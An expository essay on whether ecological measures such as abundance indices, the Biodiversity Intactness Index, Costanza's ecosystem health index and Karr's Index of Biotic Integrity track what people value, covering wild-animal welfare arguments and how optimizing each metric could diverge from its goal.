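An abundance index rises by the same amount whether an added animal lives contentedly for ten years or starves in its first week. Sentientists would want to know what the animal's life is like. Adding it changes total welfare by the enjoyment in its life minus the suffering, plus or minus any effect on other animals. If its life contains more suffering than enjoyment and no other animal benefits, adding it reduces total welfare.

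A survey counts the animals alive on the day, while a welfare total includes every animal that lived, even those that were born and died between surveys. A lake might hold 1,000 adult fish every spring even though millions of young hatch and die in between.

### The argument from reproductive strategy

Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, proposed a science that would study living things with respect to their welfare, defined as enjoyment minus suffering. Ng, an economist, argued that animals that die before they can mate probably have negative welfare. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, and Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), developed this into a case that suffering predominates in nature. Horta thinks people miss it because they picture large adult animals such as tigers and whales, although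 most animals are small and never reach adulthood. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many species produce far more young than can survive to breed.
2. Most animals of these species therefore die young.
3. Many of them can feel by the time they die.
4. Their deaths, often from hunger or predators, are painful.
5. Their short lives contain little enjoyment to make up for this.
6. Most sentient wild animals therefore have lives that are bad on balance.
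7. These animals are so numerous that their suffering exceeds the enjoyment of those that survive.

The first two steps are close to arithmetic. Ng reports that a starling lays 4 to 6 eggs at a time, an American lobster about 8,500 and a common scallop about 2 million. If a population is stable, only two of a pair's young survive to breed on average, however many the pair produces.

Suppose each pair of a fish species produces 10,000 young over its lifetime. Two survive and live for four years in mild contentment, about 70,000 hours in total. The other 9,998 die soon after hatching, and those that are sentient feel only the pain of dying. The table shows how intense that pain must be to cancel the survivors' contentment, which has an intensity of 1.

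| Time taken to die | If all the young are sentient | If one in 100 is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 42 | 4,200 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 700 |
| 2 days | 0.15 | 15 |

If all the young can feel and they take two days to starve, even slight discomfort is enough for suffering to predominate. If few can feel and they die quickly, suffering predominates only if the pain is thousands of times as intense as the contentment. The number of young alone therefore does not determine whether suffering predominates.

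### Whether the young feel pain or pleasure

Many of the young die as eggs, before they can feel anything. Tomasik cites advice from the European Food Safety Authority that fish and amphibians may be able to suffer once they can feed independently. Young striped bass hunt small crustaceans a few days after hatching, so some of them would meet this standard by then.

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, answer that larvae whose brains and sense organs are still developing may have only dim experiences. They reason that the capacity to suffer uses biological resources and would give little benefit to an animal whose survival depends mostly on luck. They acknowledge this is speculative.

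Even adult insects may not be sentient. Tomasik multiplies the probability that insects are sentient by their number, about 10¹⁸, so even a one-in-a-million chance would count as much as a trillion animals that are certainly sentient. But the same multiplication applies to any enjoyment insects have, so it makes their welfare more important without showing whether their lives are good or bad. Tomasik also accepts that insects would count for less if the intensity of feeling depends on the amount of neural tissue.

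Browning and Veit doubt that most deaths are as painful as they look. Predators usually kill quickly because prey might otherwise escape, and injured animals may feel little at first. The explorer David Livingstone recalled feeling dreamy while a lion had hold of him. Rats that encounter a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. Tomasik replies that many prey animals keep struggling violently, and that the same reasoning would make brutal slaughter on farms seem harmless, a conclusion most animal welfare scientists reject. Shock would also do little for animals that starve over several days.

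Ng wrote that it is hard to imagine positive welfare in a life that ends in starvation, capture or a failed struggle to mate. Browning and Veit object that this difficulty isn't evidence. Animals get pleasure from feeding, resting and exploring, and a young bird can do all of these before a hawk catches it. They add that being alive may itself feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys living will try harder to stay alive. Tomasik thinks a drive to survive could have the same effect without any pleasure. Browning and Veit's point is more convincing for a fledgling than for a larva that dies within an hour of hatching.

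### An error in the evolutionary model

Ng also offered a mathematical argument. Suppose that feelings evolved to reward success and punish failure, and that producing them uses up an animal's resources. Let n be the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds. If spending C_E on a success produces enjoyment E, and spending C_S on a failure produces suffering S, natural selection should settle where

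n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S).

The prime marks mean the extra feeling produced by a small increase in resources. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering take equal resources to produce, and that each further unit of resources produces less feeling than the one before. He concluded that total suffering, nS, must exceed total enjoyment, E.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that this does not follow. The table shows the result for n = 10 under three relations between spending and feeling that satisfy Ng's assumptions. One animal's suffering from failure counts as 1.

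| Feeling produced by spending C | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/4) | 2.2 | 10 |
| C^(1/2) | 10 | 10 |
| C^(3/4) | 1,000 | 10 |

More failures mean more animals that suffer, but in this model they also mean that motivating animals through suffering takes more resources, so each failure hurts less. Which effect is larger depends on how the intensity of a feeling rises with the resources used to produce it. Suffering must predominate if both the intensity and its square grow ever more slowly as resources increase, but nobody knows whether real animals meet that condition. In a talk about the paper, Groff noted that the correction does not directly challenge the simpler argument from early death or show that enjoyment predominates.

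### Brief pain and long lives

Browning and Veit also reject the last step of the argument. They say that even if most wild animals have bad lives, nature as a whole could contain more enjoyment than suffering, because the survivors live so much longer.

They test this on Horta's example of Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. Horta supposes that a million adults lay 2 million eggs each, that one egg in ten becomes a young fish with a 10 percent chance of being sentient, and that each sentient fish suffers for ten seconds before it dies. One spawning would then cause an expected 200 billion seconds of suffering, or about 6,300 years. (Horta has every adult laying eggs. If half the cod are male, the figure is about 3,200 years.)

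For a single female, the same assumptions give 2.3 days of suffering. Browning and Veit compare this with two surviving offspring that live for 16 years each. They set the intensity of the suffering at 100 and the average pleasure of the survivors at 0.1, and report that pleasure still outweighs suffering by a factor of more than eight. But their figures give a factor of about five, and cover only one spawning. If the female laid 2 million eggs in each of six seasons, suffering would outweigh pleasure.

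The outcome also depends on how intense pain and pleasure are assumed to be, and people disagree enormously about this. Tomasik would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. Giving up three years to avoid ten minutes of dying implies that the pain is roughly 160,000 times as intense as ordinary life is pleasant, far above every figure in the table about the fish. Browning and Veit think that vivid moments of agony distort such judgments, and that the quality of an average day usually matters more. Horta points out that some ethical theories don't need the comparison, because people who give priority to the worst off have reason to help animals in agony even if other animals' total enjoyment is greater.

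### Animal ethics against environmental ethics

*Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (Callicott, 1980) contrasts Leopold's land ethic, which puts the good of the whole community of life first, with the animal liberation movement, which treats pain as the ultimate evil. Leopold never gave up hunting, and he seemed indifferent to the suffering of farm animals while worrying about eroded soil and vanishing plants. Callicott thought Leopold's position was consistent, because the two ethics rest on different foundations.

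In an essay quoted on a blog (KBJ 2009), Callicott claims that animals on factory farms and in laboratories suffer no more than wild animals do from predation, disease, starvation and cold. He condemns factory farming instead for turning living processes into mechanical ones.

Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce*, argued that a wild animal that understood its prospects might reasonably prefer a farm, where it would often live longer and die less painfully. Sagoff concluded that nobody can consistently be both an environmentalist and an animal liberationist, because anyone who cares most about suffering should see nature as the greatest opportunity to reduce it.

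*How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?* discusses moving Iberian lynxes into captivity as a last resort against extinction, which could in theory also reduce their suffering. Captivity might satisfy someone who cares about the species or about the animals' comfort, but not someone who values wildness.

Callicott later urged the two camps to unite against the forces destroying the nonhuman world, in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Back Together Again* (1988). In *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic* (1998), Jamieson observed that they have many of the same enemies, and Callicott replied that this echoed his own earlier appeal. The alliance makes sense when a company wants to replace a marsh with a pig farm, but it gives no guidance when the choice is between more frogs and less suffering. A strong optimizer with only one of these goals would have no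 reason to avoid such cases.

### One wetland under two targets

In Ng's example of how birth rates affect welfare, the life of an animal that survives to breed is worth +2 and the life of one that dies early is worth −1. If an adult has ten young and three survive, their total welfare is (3 × 2) − 7 = −1. If it has five young and two survive, the total is (2 × 2) − 3 = +1.

The table applies these values to a wetland with 1,000 adult frogs in each generation. Each of the 500 pairs produces 2,000 tadpoles, and the population is stable. In the last column, an early death counts as only −0.001, as it might if tadpoles barely feel anything.

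| Plan | Adult frogs | Tadpoles that die | Welfare, early death = −1 | Welfare, early death = −0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wetland alone | 1,000 | 999,000 | −997,000 | +1,001 |
| Dig ponds and remove predators | 5,000 | 4,995,000 | −4,985,000 | +5,005 |
| Drain it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit each pair to four tadpoles | 1,000 | 1,000 | +1,000 | +1,999 |

A program that maximized the number of adult frogs would dig the ponds. If tadpoles also counted, it could raise the total by scheduling the survey just after they hatched. Sentientists who accept the value of −1 would be appalled by the plan because it adds about four million early deaths per generation.

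If an early death counts as −1, a program that maximized welfare would limit births or, if it could not, drain the wetland. Draining it would horrify ecocentrists. If an early death counts as −0.001, the same program would choose the ponds and fill the wetland with frogs. The choice therefore depends on the value of an early death, which nobody has measured.

If the program could both dig ponds and limit births, it would get the best result by the table's measures on either assumption, with 5,000 adult frogs and only 5,000 early deaths. Ng's analysis offers some support for this, since in standard models of competing species the final population sizes do not depend on birth rates. But the table covers only frogs. Newts and dragonfly larvae eat tadpoles and would go hungry in a wetland with so few. Even if the program fed them, ecocentrists would see a wild food web turned into something like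 a zoo.

Browning and Veit reject the idea that destroying habitat could be an improvement, which other philosophers have called the "logic of the logger." Even if wild lives are bad on balance, they argue, making those lives better would create value that removing the animals cannot. They also cite a warning that disrupted habitats may favor fast-breeding species, which would defeat the purpose of reducing suffering. Tomasik thinks preventing animals from existing may often be the most humane option, but he cautions against campaigning to eliminate ecosystems, partly because many people value wilderness.

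### Resistance to large interventions

The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the animal liberation movement, once said that people should leave wildlife alone because, given their record of trying to mold nature, interference would probably increase suffering. Horta replies that people already transform nature for farming and building, and would not refuse to help if the victims were human. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't remove Singer's worry, because the effects on wild animals' welfare are harder to check than a wheat harvest. Someone who removes the foxes from a valley, for example, may never learn whether its rabbits are better off.

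Ng favors extreme caution about disturbing the biosphere and thinks lowering wild birth rates would require huge scientific advances. Groff suggests that his and Ng's correction is a reason to pause before any radical action based on the belief that suffering predominates. Browning and Veit support smaller measures, such as vaccinating animals, rescuing them from disasters and feeding them during shortages. They are warier of removing predators or editing genes to reduce breeding, because such changes could take away pleasures that nobody has noticed. The reproductive argument implies that feeding could also do harm if well-fed adults produced more young than the habitat could support.

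*Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* takes a narrower position that doesn't require judging nature as a whole. It deals only with harms that people cause, mainly to vertebrates, so it would cover an animal injured by a trap but not one injured by a wolf. This position requires less ecological knowledge, but a sentientist would consider the two injuries equally important if they were equally painful.

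### Measuring how wild animals feel

Better measurements could settle part of the dispute. Stress hormones and behavior are the obvious evidence, but neither directly shows what an animal feels. For example, elk change where they feed when wolves are near, which could reflect constant fear or mere caution. Conclusions are better supported when several kinds of evidence agree. Birds appear to release natural opioids when they sing, which suggests that they enjoy it.

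Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit research organization, says scientists must validate a marker before using it to measure welfare. To do this, they predict which conditions will feel good or bad to the animal, then check whether the marker responds as expected under those conditions. This procedure can expose a useless marker, but it depends on the original predictions, which are easier to make about hunger in a deer than in a shrimp. In a 2026 paper in Wild Animal Initiative's research library, Janire Castellano Bueno and Vittoria Elliott call for wildlife researchers to include animals' feelings systematically in their work.

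So far, welfare has been easiest to study in the wild animals to which the argument from reproductive strategy applies least. Scientists have devised a ten-stage welfare assessment for free-roaming horses, which have few young and live for many years. In *The scope of wild animal welfare science*, Wild Animal Initiative says that most invertebrates are much harder to study and that it relies on other researchers to determine which animals are sentient.

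Some findings could be useful even without an answer to that question. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that reducing a population below the maximum its habitat can support could improve welfare. Researchers could test this by comparing the health and behavior of deer in crowded and uncrowded forests. If it proved true, managers would have to accept a lower abundance score to improve the deer's welfare.

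Even a validated marker could fail as a target. A program rewarded for lowering stress hormones in a deer herd could give the animals a drug that suppresses the hormones, or breed deer that produce less of them, without making any animal feel better.

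## The Biodiversity Intactness Index

Unlike the Living Planet Index, the Biodiversity Intactness Index seems to give a program that maximizes it a reason to restore the mix of animals that once lived in a place, because it compares the place's wildlife with a reference state. The reference state is usually the wildlife that lived there before modern industrial society changed the land. A score of 1, or 100 percent, means that native species are on average as abundant as in the reference state, and a score of 0 means that they are gone.

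### The original formula

Scholes and Biggs (2005), in *A biodiversity intactness index*, defined the score as a weighted average:

BII = Σ(R × A × I) / Σ(R × A).

The sums run over every combination of a species group, an ecosystem type and a land use. I is the group's population under that land use divided by its reference population, A is the area of the land use within the ecosystem, and R is the number of species in the group that live in the ecosystem.

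Suppose half of a forest region is still primary vegetation, where I is 1 for every group, and the other half has become cropland, where I is 0.4. Both halves belong to the same ecosystem, so R cancels out and the score is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70.

R matters when some groups fare worse than others. Scholes and Biggs list 23,420 plant species and 258 mammal species for South Africa, so plants would carry about 94 percent of the weight there and mammals about 1 percent. Killing every wild mammal would lower the index by about one percentage point at most if it did not affect the plants.

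Few population counts exist for most species, so Scholes and Biggs asked at least three specialists on each of five groups to estimate I for southern Africa, using large protected areas as the reference. The 4,650 estimates gave a score of 84 percent for 2000, plus or minus 7 points. Mammals scored 71 percent. Over 99 percent of the region's species still lived there, so a species count would have missed nearly all of this loss.

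The formula excludes alien species, so importing mainland snails to an island would not raise the island's score. But the formula sets no upper limit on I, so a surplus in one group offsets losses in others. In the region's shrublands, for example, the specialists estimated amphibians at 126.5 percent of their reference abundance.

### From surveys to a world map

The Natural History Museum in London leads a project called PREDICTS, which replaces most of the expert judgment with statistics. De Palma, Hoskins and colleagues (2021), in *Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index in tropical and subtropical forest*, describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

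1. The team collects field surveys that compared several sites under different land uses.
2. One statistical model estimates how the total number of organisms at a site varies with land use, the intensity of that use, human population density and roads.
3. A second model estimates compositional similarity, the share of a site's organisms that belong to species also present at an undisturbed site in the same survey.
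4. The team applies both models to every cell of a world map of these pressures and multiplies the two results.

If a typical field has 80 percent as many organisms as the forest, and half of the field's organisms belong to forest species, cropland scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Surveyors have visited only a tiny fraction of the map cells, so a typical cell's score is predicted from its mapped land use and the people and roads nearby.

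Newbold, Hudson and colleagues (2016), in *Has land use pushed terrestrial biodiversity beyond the planetary boundary?*, made the first global estimate this way, using 2.4 million records of 39,123 species. They estimated that the index averaged 84.6 percent across the world's land in 2005, and that it had fallen below 90 percent, a proposed safe limit, on 58.1 percent of that land.

That limit comes from the planetary boundaries framework, which estimates how much people can change the Earth before its basic systems become unreliable. It is a cautious guess, since its proposers thought the true limit could lie anywhere from 90 percent down to 30 percent. De Palma and colleagues say it is unclear whether any such threshold exists. A score slightly above or below 90 percent therefore does not show whether an ecosystem is safe or about to fail.

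Later estimates are lower, mostly because the methods changed. For tropical and subtropical forests, the 2016 method gave an average of 92 percent, while De Palma and colleagues estimated 61.7 percent for 2012. They used stricter maps of primary forest, fitted the models to tropical data alone, and compared sites with primary vegetation that people had barely used, whereas the earlier work accepted any primary vegetation. The 30-point revision is about 16 times the 1.9-point decline they measured between 2001 and 2012.

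The Natural History Museum put the global score for 2020 at 75 percent, or below 69 percent if more productive land is given more weight. *Temporal Trends in Biodiversity Intactness Vary with Baseline Levels Across Regions* (2025) analyzed the museum's national figures for 2000 to 2020, the last six years of which are projections. The average country scored 0.76, and scores fell in 56 percent of countries. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates scored a perfect 1.00, which suggests that little of their desert has been converted but does not mean they are rich in life.

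The newest maps divide the land into cells about 100 meters wide. Vizzuality (2026), a company that builds environmental data tools, released them in September with the mapping company Impact Observatory. On these maps, about 4 million square kilometers, an area larger than India, fell from above 0.90 to below it between 2017 and 2025. A cell that slips from 0.91 to 0.89 adds as much to this total as one that is paved over. In *Global 100m Projections of Biodiversity Intactness for the years 2017-2025 (v1.1)*, Gassert, Mazzarello and Hyde (2026) report updating the input maps but leaving the model's coefficients unchanged. The trend therefore shows how pressures on the land changed but adds no new evidence about how wildlife responded.

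### Whether the maps match the land

In *The Biodiversity Intactness Index may underestimate losses*, Martin, Green and Balmford (2019) noted that the 2016 map gave scores above 90 percent to much of Southeast Asia and eastern Madagascar, where people have cleared a lot of forest and many species are threatened. In a finer map of the United Kingdom, the centers of large cities scored above 50 percent, and plantations of non-native conifers scored highest, above 95 percent.

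They then compared the index with biomass intactness, the weight of a place's plants relative to what would grow there without people. By this measure, the world has only about half of its natural plant biomass left. Across 32 biodiversity hotspots, regions with many unique species and little remaining primary vegetation, the places that had lost the most biomass tended to have the highest scores on the index. A forest can lose its largest trees and keep most of its birds, but that would explain a weak relationship between the two measures better than a reversed one.

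*A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa* (Clements, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a more direct comparison. It returned to the original approach with 200 African experts, who put the region at 76 percent, give or take 14 points. They scored Rwanda at 48 percent and Nigeria at 53 percent, although the 2016 model had placed both above 90 percent. But they scored southern Africa at 80 percent, higher than the model's 74. Compared with the experts, the model overrated wet areas such as forests and underrated dry ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in its average of 84 percent for the whole region.

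Experts can share a mistaken belief, and Clements and colleagues could not check most of their scores in the field. Their map shows lower scores where human pressure is higher, as expected, but the pressure maps are based partly on similar land-cover data.

*The challenges of broad-scale biodiversity intactness estimation* (Nyström, Mandle and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of abundance built like De Palma and colleagues'. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the data used to fit it, but only 0.10 with data left out of the fitting. The correlation fell partly because the model includes a separate adjustment for each survey, which is unavailable for places nobody has surveyed. National averages could still be useful if local errors cancel out, and De Palma and colleagues advise against relying on single cells or single years. The result is more worrying if landowners are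 to be paid according to the scores of individual farms.

The Natural History Museum publishes a list of the index's limitations. Untouched places are rare and long-term data are scarce, so the museum uses barely disturbed sites as the baseline and assumes they resemble pristine ones. If those sites have already lost their large animals, a place without large animals can look intact. The database usually cannot distinguish invasive species from native ones, so an invasive grass that grows at the baseline site counts as original, and its spread can raise the similarity score. The models also include only basic information about a landscape's history, so they may give an ancient wood and a much younger one nearly the same score.

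In *The Biodiversity Intactness Index* (2026), Purvis, De Palma and colleagues agree that their 2016 estimate understated losses, and say that a decade of work has overcome many of the early problems. The database now covers more than 50,000 sites and 75,000 species. The index's accuracy also matters more now, because the financial data company Bloomberg uses it to summarize biodiversity risks for nearly 50,000 companies.

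### What an average permits

Because the index is an average, someone trying to maximize it can offset the destruction of one ecosystem with gains elsewhere, and better data would not change this. Suppose a cloud forest covers 1 percent of a country and scores 1, while pasture covers the rest and scores 0.5. The country's score is 0.505. A mining company then turns the whole forest into a quarry that scores 0, which lowers the country's score by 0.01. The government could make up the loss by letting 3.4 percent of the pasture grow into young forest that scores 0.8. The index would return to 0.505, but every species that lived only in the cloud forest would be extinct.

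Weighting by species richness, as in the original formula, makes the quarry lower the index more. If the cloud forest has five times as many species as the pasture's original ecosystem, it carries nearly 5 percent of the weight, and the government must restore more pasture to compensate. But the weighting doesn't account for whether the forest's species live anywhere else.

The index also averages over the organisms at a site, which favors common species. Stimpson, Bull and Milner-Gulland, in *Comparing mean species abundance and the biodiversity intactness index to guide robust*, biodiversity investment decisions, write out the formula behind the museum's recent method. Let N₀ be the number of organisms in the reference state and N the number now. For each species, take the smaller of its two counts, and call the sum of these the overlap, V. The formula then simplifies to

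- V / N₀, if N is no larger than N₀
- (V / N₀) × (N / N₀), if N is larger than N₀.

The table applies the index to a wood that originally had 90 sparrows and one bird from each of ten rarer species. The last column shows mean species abundance, another measure, which gives every original species equal weight and caps each one at its original abundance.

| State of the wood | Birds now | Intactness index | Mean species abundance |
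|---|---|---|---|
| Reference state | 90 sparrows, 10 rarer birds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The rarer species disappear | 90 sparrows | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| The sparrows then double | 180 sparrows | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| Foreign starlings arrive instead | 90 sparrows, 90 starlings | 1.62 | 0.09 |

Losing ten of the eleven species leaves the wood's score exactly at the proposed safe limit. Adding sparrows or starlings then raises the score far above that of the reference state. For one real comparison of farmland with natural vegetation, Stimpson and colleagues calculated a score of 231. It was that high because dozens of new beetle species had arrived in large numbers, while the few native ones had almost vanished.

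As they point out, analysts can cap the score at 1 and count only native species. This would remove the reward for starlings, but doubling the sparrows would still give the wood a perfect score. Mean species abundance is harder to inflate this way, but it is still an average over species, so a planner could let one species die out without lowering the score if enough others recovered.

### Changing the map instead of the land

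Anyone optimizing the modeled index needs to change only the model's inputs. De Palma and colleagues explain that global land-use maps rarely separate tree plantations from other forests, so they grouped plantations with secondary vegetation, the growth that returns after people clear or abandon land. This grouping makes real regrowth look somewhat worse and plantations look better.

The experts surveyed by Clements and colleagues gave African cropland an average intactness score of 48 percent and timber plantations 29 percent. If a company replaces maize fields with eucalyptus, wildlife will probably decline, but a map that classifies the new trees as recovering forest would show an improvement. Clements and colleagues also report that some global assessments make a related error by treating Africa's natural rangelands as degraded land suitable for tree planting, which can harm both the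 wildlife and the herders who live there.

| Action | Likely effect on wildlife | Effect on the modeled score |
|---|---|---|
| Poachers empty a primary forest of large animals | Large loss | None, if land use, population and roads stay the same |
| Rangers bring the animals back | Large gain | None |
| A company plants eucalyptus on cropland | Probably a loss | A gain, if the map shows secondary vegetation |
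| Farmers abandon a field | A slow gain over decades | An immediate gain |
| An official relabels cropland as secondary vegetation | None | A gain |

De Palma and colleagues give a real example of the immediate gain. They call their largest increase, in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, overly optimistic because people had abandoned farmland there and recovery takes time. Human population density is another input, so a program could also raise the score in some places by moving villagers away, whether or not they were harming anything.

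The model can still help a government see where pressure on nature is growing, because the pressures it includes usually harm wildlife. Problems arise when the program can change how the map records a pressure instead of reducing it. Relabeling a field takes almost no effort, so a strong optimizer would do that first.

The Natural History Museum's *Biodiversity Intactness Index* page also notes that projections assume a constant relationship between human activity and biodiversity. An optimizer would tend to break that assumption by selecting unusual forms of land use that the map places in a favorable class but that would be rare in the surveys behind the model.

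### When a stable index stands for no extinctions

Modelers have already used the index as a proxy for a different goal. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) is an association of research groups that build computer scenarios of future energy, land use and climate. One of its 2026 criteria for judging these scenarios, *Sustainability Concern|Biodiversity*, concerns the treaty's aim of halting human-caused extinctions by 2030. The consortium interprets this aim as a rate of change in the Biodiversity Intactness Index of zero or higher.

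The substitution is understandable because scenario models project how much land will be forest or farmland, which the index needs, but do not follow individual species. But a country or region can meet either goal while missing the other. The country with the quarry would pass because its index stayed steady, despite many extinctions. Southern Africa would have failed in the 1990s, when its index fell by an estimated 0.8 points, even if no species had died out. The Natural History Museum also says its projections omit the direct effects of climate change, so a scenario could pass while rising temperatures drove mountain species to extinction.

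The criterion can still serve as a rough filter that rejects scenarios in which farms spread rapidly into forests. It would do more harm in a program that searched for the cheapest scenario that passed. Such a program could leave a small, expensive habitat unprotected if restoring cheap land elsewhere kept the average steady.

### Whether the past state is worth copying

Even with a full count of every species, the index would still measure closeness to a reference state that someone has to choose. Scholes and Biggs preferred the period before modern industry because it is easy to grasp, and suggested other dates for regions that people had already transformed by then. The United Kingdom's score of 53 percent would be higher if the museum compared the country's wildlife with that of 1950.

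Few of the ethical views described earlier value resemblance to the past for its own sake. Leopold's respect for the integrity of the land community comes closest, but he thought land could be healthy after losing some of its original animals. Sentientists would judge a return to the old numbers by its effect on welfare, which could be good or bad. Rolston wants lineages to continue, which does not require each species to be as common as it was in 1700. Holland and O'Neill would object to choosing any single date. The ballast plants at Reposaari are part of the port's history, but they are alien species, so replacing them with native plants would raise the original index.

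The reference state is easier to defend as a proxy. Stimpson and colleagues suggest that people who value the intact state in itself should prefer mean species abundance, because it gives rare species equal weight. People who care mainly about the benefits they get from ecosystems have more reason to use an intactness index restricted to native species, since common species provide most of those benefits. Stimpson and colleagues also describe a stewardship view, on which companies should help ecosystems flourish whether or not they resemble earlier ones, so a new mix of species can be as good as the old one.

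The index can also serve as evidence of wildness, because places that people have left alone tend to score well. But this connection weakens once someone works to raise the score. Managers could cull, restock and replant a forest every year to keep each species at its reference number. The forest would have a perfect score, but Elliot would no longer call it wild. As the climate warmed, managers would have to intervene more each year to maintain the same mix of species.

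## Ecosystem health and ecological integrity

Measures of ecosystem health score how well an ecosystem works now and how well it recovers from damage. They are meant to avoid the need to choose a past state as a reference. Measures of ecological integrity keep the reference state but compare more than abundance with it. *Reconciling Different Forms of Ecological Integrity* (Mendez Angarita, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) cites the biodiversity treaty's definition, under which an ecosystem has integrity if its physical structure, mix of species and the way it works can stay within the limits of natural variation.

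### A healthy forest without integrity

In the nineteenth century, the British planted trees and shrubs from several continents on a nearly bare mountain on Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic. A cloud forest now covers the summit. The forest is productive, catches water from the clouds and renews itself, so by most definitions it is healthy. But it has little ecological integrity, because few of its species lived there before people arrived, and the introduced plants have partly displaced some native ferns.

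Karr (1996), in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same*, treats integrity and health as goals for different places. Integrity is the goal for parks and reserves, where the species and processes that evolved at a site can continue. Health is the goal for land that people farm, log or build on. For Karr, healthy land use must not degrade the site for future use or degrade places beyond it. A wheat field that loses its soil or leaks fertilizer into a river does not meet these conditions, and Karr thinks most modern farms and cities don't either.

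Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, makes ecosystem health the general aim and calls a return to some earlier state arbitrary. By one account, the first Australians drove many large plant-eating animals extinct and turned dense woodland into open woodland, which they burned almost every year. Anyone restoring that land would have to choose between the dense woodland that existed before people arrived and the open woodland that then lasted 10,000 years. Costanza would rather design healthy ecosystems that provide benefits such as clean water, and these may be new mixtures of species.

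People can abuse this freedom. Ensia's *Novel ecosystems are a Trojan horse for conservation* describes a sugarcane grower in Colombia who illegally cleared forest up to the edges of rivers, then defended the clearing by citing the scientists who developed the idea of novel ecosystems.

### Vigor, organization and resilience

Costanza's health index is

H = V × O × R.

V is vigor, the ecosystem's activity or productivity. O is organization, which reflects the diversity of its species and the connections between them. R is resilience, the ecosystem's ability to withstand stress and recover. O and R run from 0 to 1, but V has no upper limit. Because the formula multiplies the three, an ecosystem that entirely lacks one of them scores zero.

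Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, explain how to measure each component. Vigor is the easiest, since ecologists can measure how much energy plants capture through photosynthesis. Resilience is the largest stress from which the ecosystem can recover, divided by the time recovery takes. Estimating it usually requires a simulation. For organization, they suggest a quantity called average mutual information:

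AMI = Σ (Tᵢⱼ / T) × log(Tᵢⱼ × T / (Tᵢ × Tⱼ)).

Here Tᵢⱼ is the flow of food or other material from species i to species j, Tᵢ is the total flow out of i, Tⱼ is the total flow into j, and T is the sum of all flows. The result is high when each species feeds on only a few others. Costanza and Mageau also suggest a possible stand-in for resilience, the number of spare routes food can take through the web if one fails.

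The table applies these two measures to a food web in which two equally productive plants feed two insect species, each preferring a different plant. Both measures are scaled so that 1 is the highest value this web can reach.

| Each insect's diet | Organization | Spare routes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its preferred plant only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 89 percent from its preferred plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
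| Half from each plant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The product of organization and resilience is highest in the middle, which fits Costanza and Mageau's view that a healthy ecosystem balances the two. But the product cannot exceed 0.25 here, so once a planner has arranged the best diets, only more vigor can raise H further.

Fertilizer is an obvious way to raise vigor. Costanza argues that artificial eutrophication, in which surplus nutrients feed a burst of algae, usually harms organization and resilience by more than it raises vigor. But H still rises if the gain in vigor outweighs those losses. Suppose a clear lake has a vigor of 100 and organization and resilience of 0.8 each, so that H is 64. Fertilizer then lowers organization to 0.5 and resilience to 0.4. If vigor triples, H falls to 60. If vigor rises to 320, H is still 64, and anyone who looks only at H would miss the damage. If vigor rises to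 400, H rises to 80. A strong optimizer would search for lakes where fertilizer raises H despite the damage.

Another reason Costanza and Mageau call artificial eutrophication unhealthy is that it ends the life of a clear lake too soon. The formula for H does not test for this. It also ranks a naturally nutrient-poor lake below a richer one with the same organization and resilience, although nothing is wrong with the poorer lake.

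### Scoring a stream by its fish

The best-known measure of integrity is the Index of Biotic Integrity, which Karr introduced in *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* (1981). Angermeier, Karr and colleagues (2026) report in *Igniting the transition from water quality to biological condition and ecological health* that the 1981 paper has been cited more than 4,500 times.

Since 1972, American law has aimed to restore the physical, chemical and biological integrity of the country's waters, but agencies mostly measured chemicals. *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters* (Karr, Fausch and colleagues, 1986) cites a national study of degraded stream segments. Chemical problems had reduced the potential for fishing in 56 percent of the segments, but so had habitat damage in 50 percent and altered water flow in 67 percent. Karr later warned against applying the law as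 if its goal were distilled water running down concrete channels.

To calculate the index, surveyors catch a representative sample of the fish in a stretch of stream and record 12 metrics:

- **Species:** the total number of species; the numbers of darter, sunfish and sucker species; the number of species that tolerate little disturbance; and the share of green sunfish, a hardy fish that often dominates damaged streams
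- **Feeding:** the shares of omnivores, insect-eating minnows and top predators
- **Abundance and condition:** the number of fish, the share of hybrids, and the share with disease or deformities

Each metric scores 5 if it is close to the value expected at a relatively undisturbed stream of similar size in the same region, 3 if it is somewhat off and 1 if it is far off. In the American Midwest, for example, a stream scores 5 if fewer than 20 percent of its fish are omnivores and 1 if more than 45 percent are. The total runs from 12 to 60. Karr's first examples included these three small streams:

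| | Jordan Creek | Wertz Woods | Station 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| Intolerant species | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Omnivores | 5% | 16% | 57% |
| Top predators | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Total score | 58 | 44 | 32 |
| Class | Excellent | Fair | Poor |

Separate metrics help identify the cause of damage. Karr and colleagues report that treated sewage reduced the total number of fish and changed how the community fed, while altered habitat mainly affected darters. A diversity index could stay the same after such damage, or even rise, if a stream goes from many species, some of them rare, to a few equally common ones.

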